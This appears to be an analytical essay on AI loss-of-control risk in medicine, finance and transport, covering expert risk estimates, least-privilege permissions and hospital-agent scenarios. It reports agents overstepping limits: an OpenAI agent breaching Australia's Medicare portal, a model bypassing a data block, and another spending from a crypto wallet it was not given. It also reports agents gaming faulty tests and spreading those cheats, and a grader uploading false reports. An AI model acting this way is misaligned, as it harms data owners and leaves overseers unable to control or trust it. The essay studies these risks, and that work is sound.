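The experts judged that each of the 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Five risks stayed above 10% with these precautions. Loss of agency wasn't among them, so its chance must be between about 5% and 10%. It wasn't among the five most severe risks without new precautions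 either.

In written comments, some experts came close to arguing that many small handovers could add up to a loss of control. One put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10%, or 5% with precautions, reasoning that cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another expected people to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they couldn't "just turn it off" and find the fault.

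Even a 5% chance would be very high for harm on this scale. But these estimates are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues give several reasons to treat them cautiously. People who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though their definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths instead of one million.

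The five-year period is also a poor fit for the cumulative argument, because a gradual loss of control might take decades. The definition of catastrophe covers many kinds of harm, so an expert could give a high figure because they expect financial losses, for example, without expecting people to lose control of their institutions.

The panel was more worried about AI concentrating power in a few hands. It put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 18% without new precautions and 11% with them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, suggests that safeguards on AI models may not be enough when the pressure comes from competition or replacing human labour. It mentions competition policy and labour protections as possible additions. That agrees with Critch, since making one company's model safer doesn't stop its rivals from neglecting safety.

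### What would count as evidence?

The argument is about a slow process, so people could easily think that any new AI product confirms it or that any quiet year refutes it. More specific observations would help avoid this.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Success brings wider autonomy | Regulators repeatedly widen permissions before earlier trials have produced results | Permissions stay the same for years after a success, or regulators regularly narrow them |
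| Wider autonomy weakens oversight | Organisations cut sampling and audits as they automate more decisions | Organisations check more as they automate more, and reviewers still catch planted errors |
| Lost oversight is hard to restore | Officials decide that a system is unsafe but leave it running because they have no alternative | Organisations switch off large, established systems and keep essential services going |
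| People can't steer institutions | Voters win a change in the law, but automated institutions can't or won't carry it out | Heavily automated institutions change course when the public demands it |

Utah's new pilots and California's freeway ban already provide evidence on opposite sides of the first row. Evidence for the second row is harder to get, because companies rarely publish how much they spend on checking or how many planted errors their reviewers catch. Regulators could ask for both figures.

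A failed attempt to withdraw a system would be especially strong evidence for the cumulative argument. The withdrawals so far have been fairly easy. A serious fault in software that reads most of a country's urgent scans would be a harder test. If health officials switched the software off and patients still got their results in time, the argument would look considerably weaker.

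## Does it matter that the same general-purpose models are entering all three sectors?

A specialised system can do harm only through the task it was built for. Software that reads most of a country's urgent scans could do enormous harm by misreading them, and a driving system could crash a car, but neither could open a bank account. A general-purpose model's abilities depend much more on what people connect it to. The same language model might answer patients' questions for one company and pay invoices for another.

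This leads to a second argument about loss of control, separate from the one about many small handovers. Here the danger comes from giving a capable agent broad access, which an organisation could do in an afternoon even if it had never automated anything before. The argument doesn't depend on institutions gradually losing the ability to work without AI, and driverless taxis and fraud filters hardly matter to it.

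General-purpose models have reached medicine and finance. The FDA has cleared a diabetes product that contains a language model, and most of the UK financial firms in the Bank of England's latest survey have deployed AI agents. Transport is at an earlier stage. In 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini, but transport companies may well use such models in the offices that handle bookings and repairs before they use them to drive many cars.

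### Capability, disposition and permissions

An agent does harm outside its task only if it is capable of the harmful action, its training has left it disposed to take that action in some circumstances, and its permissions fail to prevent it.

Suppose a hospital's agent carries out 2,000 tasks a day and attempts something its instructions forbid in one task out of 10,000, or about once every five days. If the hospital's software blocks 99% of these attempts, one gets through about every 500 days. Now suppose the supplier switches to a more capable model that attempts forbidden actions just as rarely but gets past the software in 10% of its attempts. One attempt then gets through about every 50 days, although the hospital has changed nothing.

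Nobody can yet measure capability or disposition well enough to say exactly when a model becomes dangerous. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three levers outside the model:

- **Deployment context** is the use of a system combined with the place where people use it. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less risky than one that helps to choose targets. Stix and colleagues recommend checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
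- **Affordances** are the connections and resources through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. An organisation should ask whether the task needs each one at all.
- **Permissions** are the actions a system is authorised to take with those connections. It should have only the permissions its task requires, a rule that security engineers call least privilege.

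It is easy to overlook the difference between what an agent is able to do (its affordances) and what it is allowed to do (its permissions). A hospital that tells its agent never to make payments but leaves it logged in to the payment system is relying on the agent's disposition to obey. The instruction matters much less if the hospital removes the login.

### A hospital agent that drafts, sends and pays

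In this hypothetical example, a hospital introduces an agent to help with paperwork and widens its role twice.

| Stage | New affordance | New permission | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Access to patient records | Write appointment letters for a clerk to check | A clerk overlooks a wrong date |
| Sends | Access to the email system | Send the letters without a check | Hundreds of patients get the wrong date |
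| Pays | Access to the payment system | Pay listed suppliers up to £5,000 a day in total | The hospital pays false invoices |

The hospital might use the same model at every stage, and the agent might make mistakes equally often at each. But once a letter has been sent, a clerk can no longer correct the draft or take the letter back.

Two permissions can also create a risk that neither creates alone. At the second stage, the hospital's agent can both read records and send email, so it could email records to a stranger. Three permissions form three pairs, but ten form 45, so a hospital that considers each new permission by itself can easily miss a dangerous combination.

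The payment limit is useful because it works whatever the cause of the mistake. The agent might misread an invoice, accept a forged one or complete its task in a way nobody intended. If the bank's software enforces the limit and nobody notices the fault for 30 days, the hospital loses at most £150,000. A limit that appears only in the agent's instructions does not guarantee that maximum.

Stix and colleagues don't expect these levers to be enough forever. Restrictions make an agent less useful, so organisations will be tempted to loosen them, and a more advanced system might get around them or persuade people to grant it more access. They fear a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough capability and access that misalignment (acting against its developers' intentions) or an ordinary malfunction could cause loss of control. They think most paths from that state eventually lead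 to loss of control.

That conclusion depends heavily on the word "eventually". If a trigger had a 1% chance of occurring each year, the chance would be about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. People could also withdraw the access in the meantime. Stix and colleagues give no probability. In 2025 they noted an apparent expert consensus that AI wasn't yet capable enough to cause loss of control. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgement needs updating.

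### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked its agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or individual patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

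OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after going back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff didn't see the email until the next afternoon.

According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the breach happened during training and involved an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of the incident. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that the activity also involved websites or systems linked to three other Australian public bodies.

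*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model being tested on 26 June used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it to pay for something. Its written reasoning mentioned the question of permission, then described the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

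These agents didn't need aims of their own to go wrong. The Medicare agent was still researching medical spending when it broke into the portal. Adewumi and colleagues reserve the highest level of autonomy for systems that develop their own objectives, but an agent below that level can do harm by pursuing a human's objective in ways nobody authorised.

The breach was also far from loss of control in the narrow sense. It was probably a deviation, the mildest of the Playbook's three categories. Stix and colleagues think some deviations may be early warnings of worse events. This one at least shows that an agent can be both able and disposed to break into a health agency's system.

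### Cheating that spreads between agents

Organisations are also starting to run agents in teams, where one agent can learn from another's misconduct. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It also received instructions not to cheat to pass the test, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

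In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of members' earlier work, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat showed them a way to pass the test, while every honest program failed it.

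Warnings worked much better when they came early, before the system had labelled a cheat as accepted. With one cheater in the file and no accepted label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning. That fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 when there were two warnings. Once the system had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

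Starting again with a fresh agent also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, not much more than the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat.

A hospital's billing agents might similarly exaggerate diagnoses if they can see that an insurer's software accepted an earlier claim with an exaggerated one. But Vaid studied only programming problems with an impossible test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are good evidence that misconduct can spread between agents, but they don't show how often it would in a hospital or bank.

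### When many firms use one model

Firms that use the same model can make the same mistake even if their agents never interact, much as similar trading models can all sell at once.

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model in the same way, that could rise to 100 in 1,000. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who examined the lenders separately would not see that more good applicants were unable to get a loan from any of them.

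Using different models may not solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

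The study used multiple-choice tests and a task of screening job applications, so it doesn't measure how often hospitals or banks fail together. Some of the agreement might come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. Still, the agreement is a good reason not to treat models from two suppliers as independent opinions.

AI reviewers can also share blind spots with the agents they check. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewing model normally misses 10% of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the agent's errors, about 2 of the 20 get through. If it shares the blind spots behind half of the 20 errors, it misses those 10 and about 1 of the other 10, so about 11 get through, although a hospital that tested the reviewer on another system's errors would expect about 2.

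In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy.

Systems that share a model don't always miss the same problems, however. Vaid's reviewer used gpt-5.6-luna, the same model as the agents it reviewed, yet it rejected 171 of the 172 cheats. The rule was explicit and the reviewer could read the code, which probably made the cheats easier to recognise.

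OpenAI's experience was worse. Forlini reports that when its model bypassed the block on the hospital bed data, an automated grader didn't consistently flag this. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, so people may struggle to check the oversight itself. Planted errors can test AI reviewers as well as human ones, as long as people choose the errors.

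### Four objections

None of the OpenAI incidents came from a licensed medical product, a bank's payment system or a driverless car. This is an important limit on the evidence, because a company that sells a medical device would have to test it, and a public product should have safeguards that the Medicare agent lacked. But public products have had smaller failures of the same kind. Stix and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bought something after its user asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying. Licensing also controls only the systems that a sector chooses to use. Services Australia hadn't deployed the agent that broke into its portal, so it couldn't withdraw a permit or switch the agent off.

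Narrow permissions can often contain such failures, which is a stronger objection. Bengio and colleagues include least privilege among ten principles for managing agents and say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, removing the access that the Medicare agent used.

However, permissions can fail if the software that enforces them is flawed, as the Medicare portal was. Narrow permissions also don't prevent misconduct within an allowed task. Vaid's agents worked in private copies of their files with five simple tools, which limited the damage they could do, but they could still submit dishonest work. Similarly, a hospital agent allowed to pay only listed suppliers could pay a false invoice from one of them.

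Another reply is that people found and corrected the problems. OpenAI searched its old records, and in September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which it voluntarily discloses such cases. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company's strategy chief told the inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat. Nineteen cases are also very few compared with billions of runs, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many it missed.

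There are some signs that detection is getting faster. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload false reports of what it had found, and the company disclosed this by 16 October. That is much faster than 83 days, but still too slow for a hospital whose agent makes payments the hospital can't recover.

Newer models often behave better than older ones, but not always. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The table shows how many agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the file.

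| OpenAI model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1, the oldest of the three | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

How the companies rank may also depend on the test. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A hospital or bank therefore can't assume that the latest model is safer for its purposes. It has to test the agent with the tools, permissions and fellow agents it will have in practice, and test it again whenever the supplier changes the model. If many firms use the same model, they may all have to retest at about the same time.
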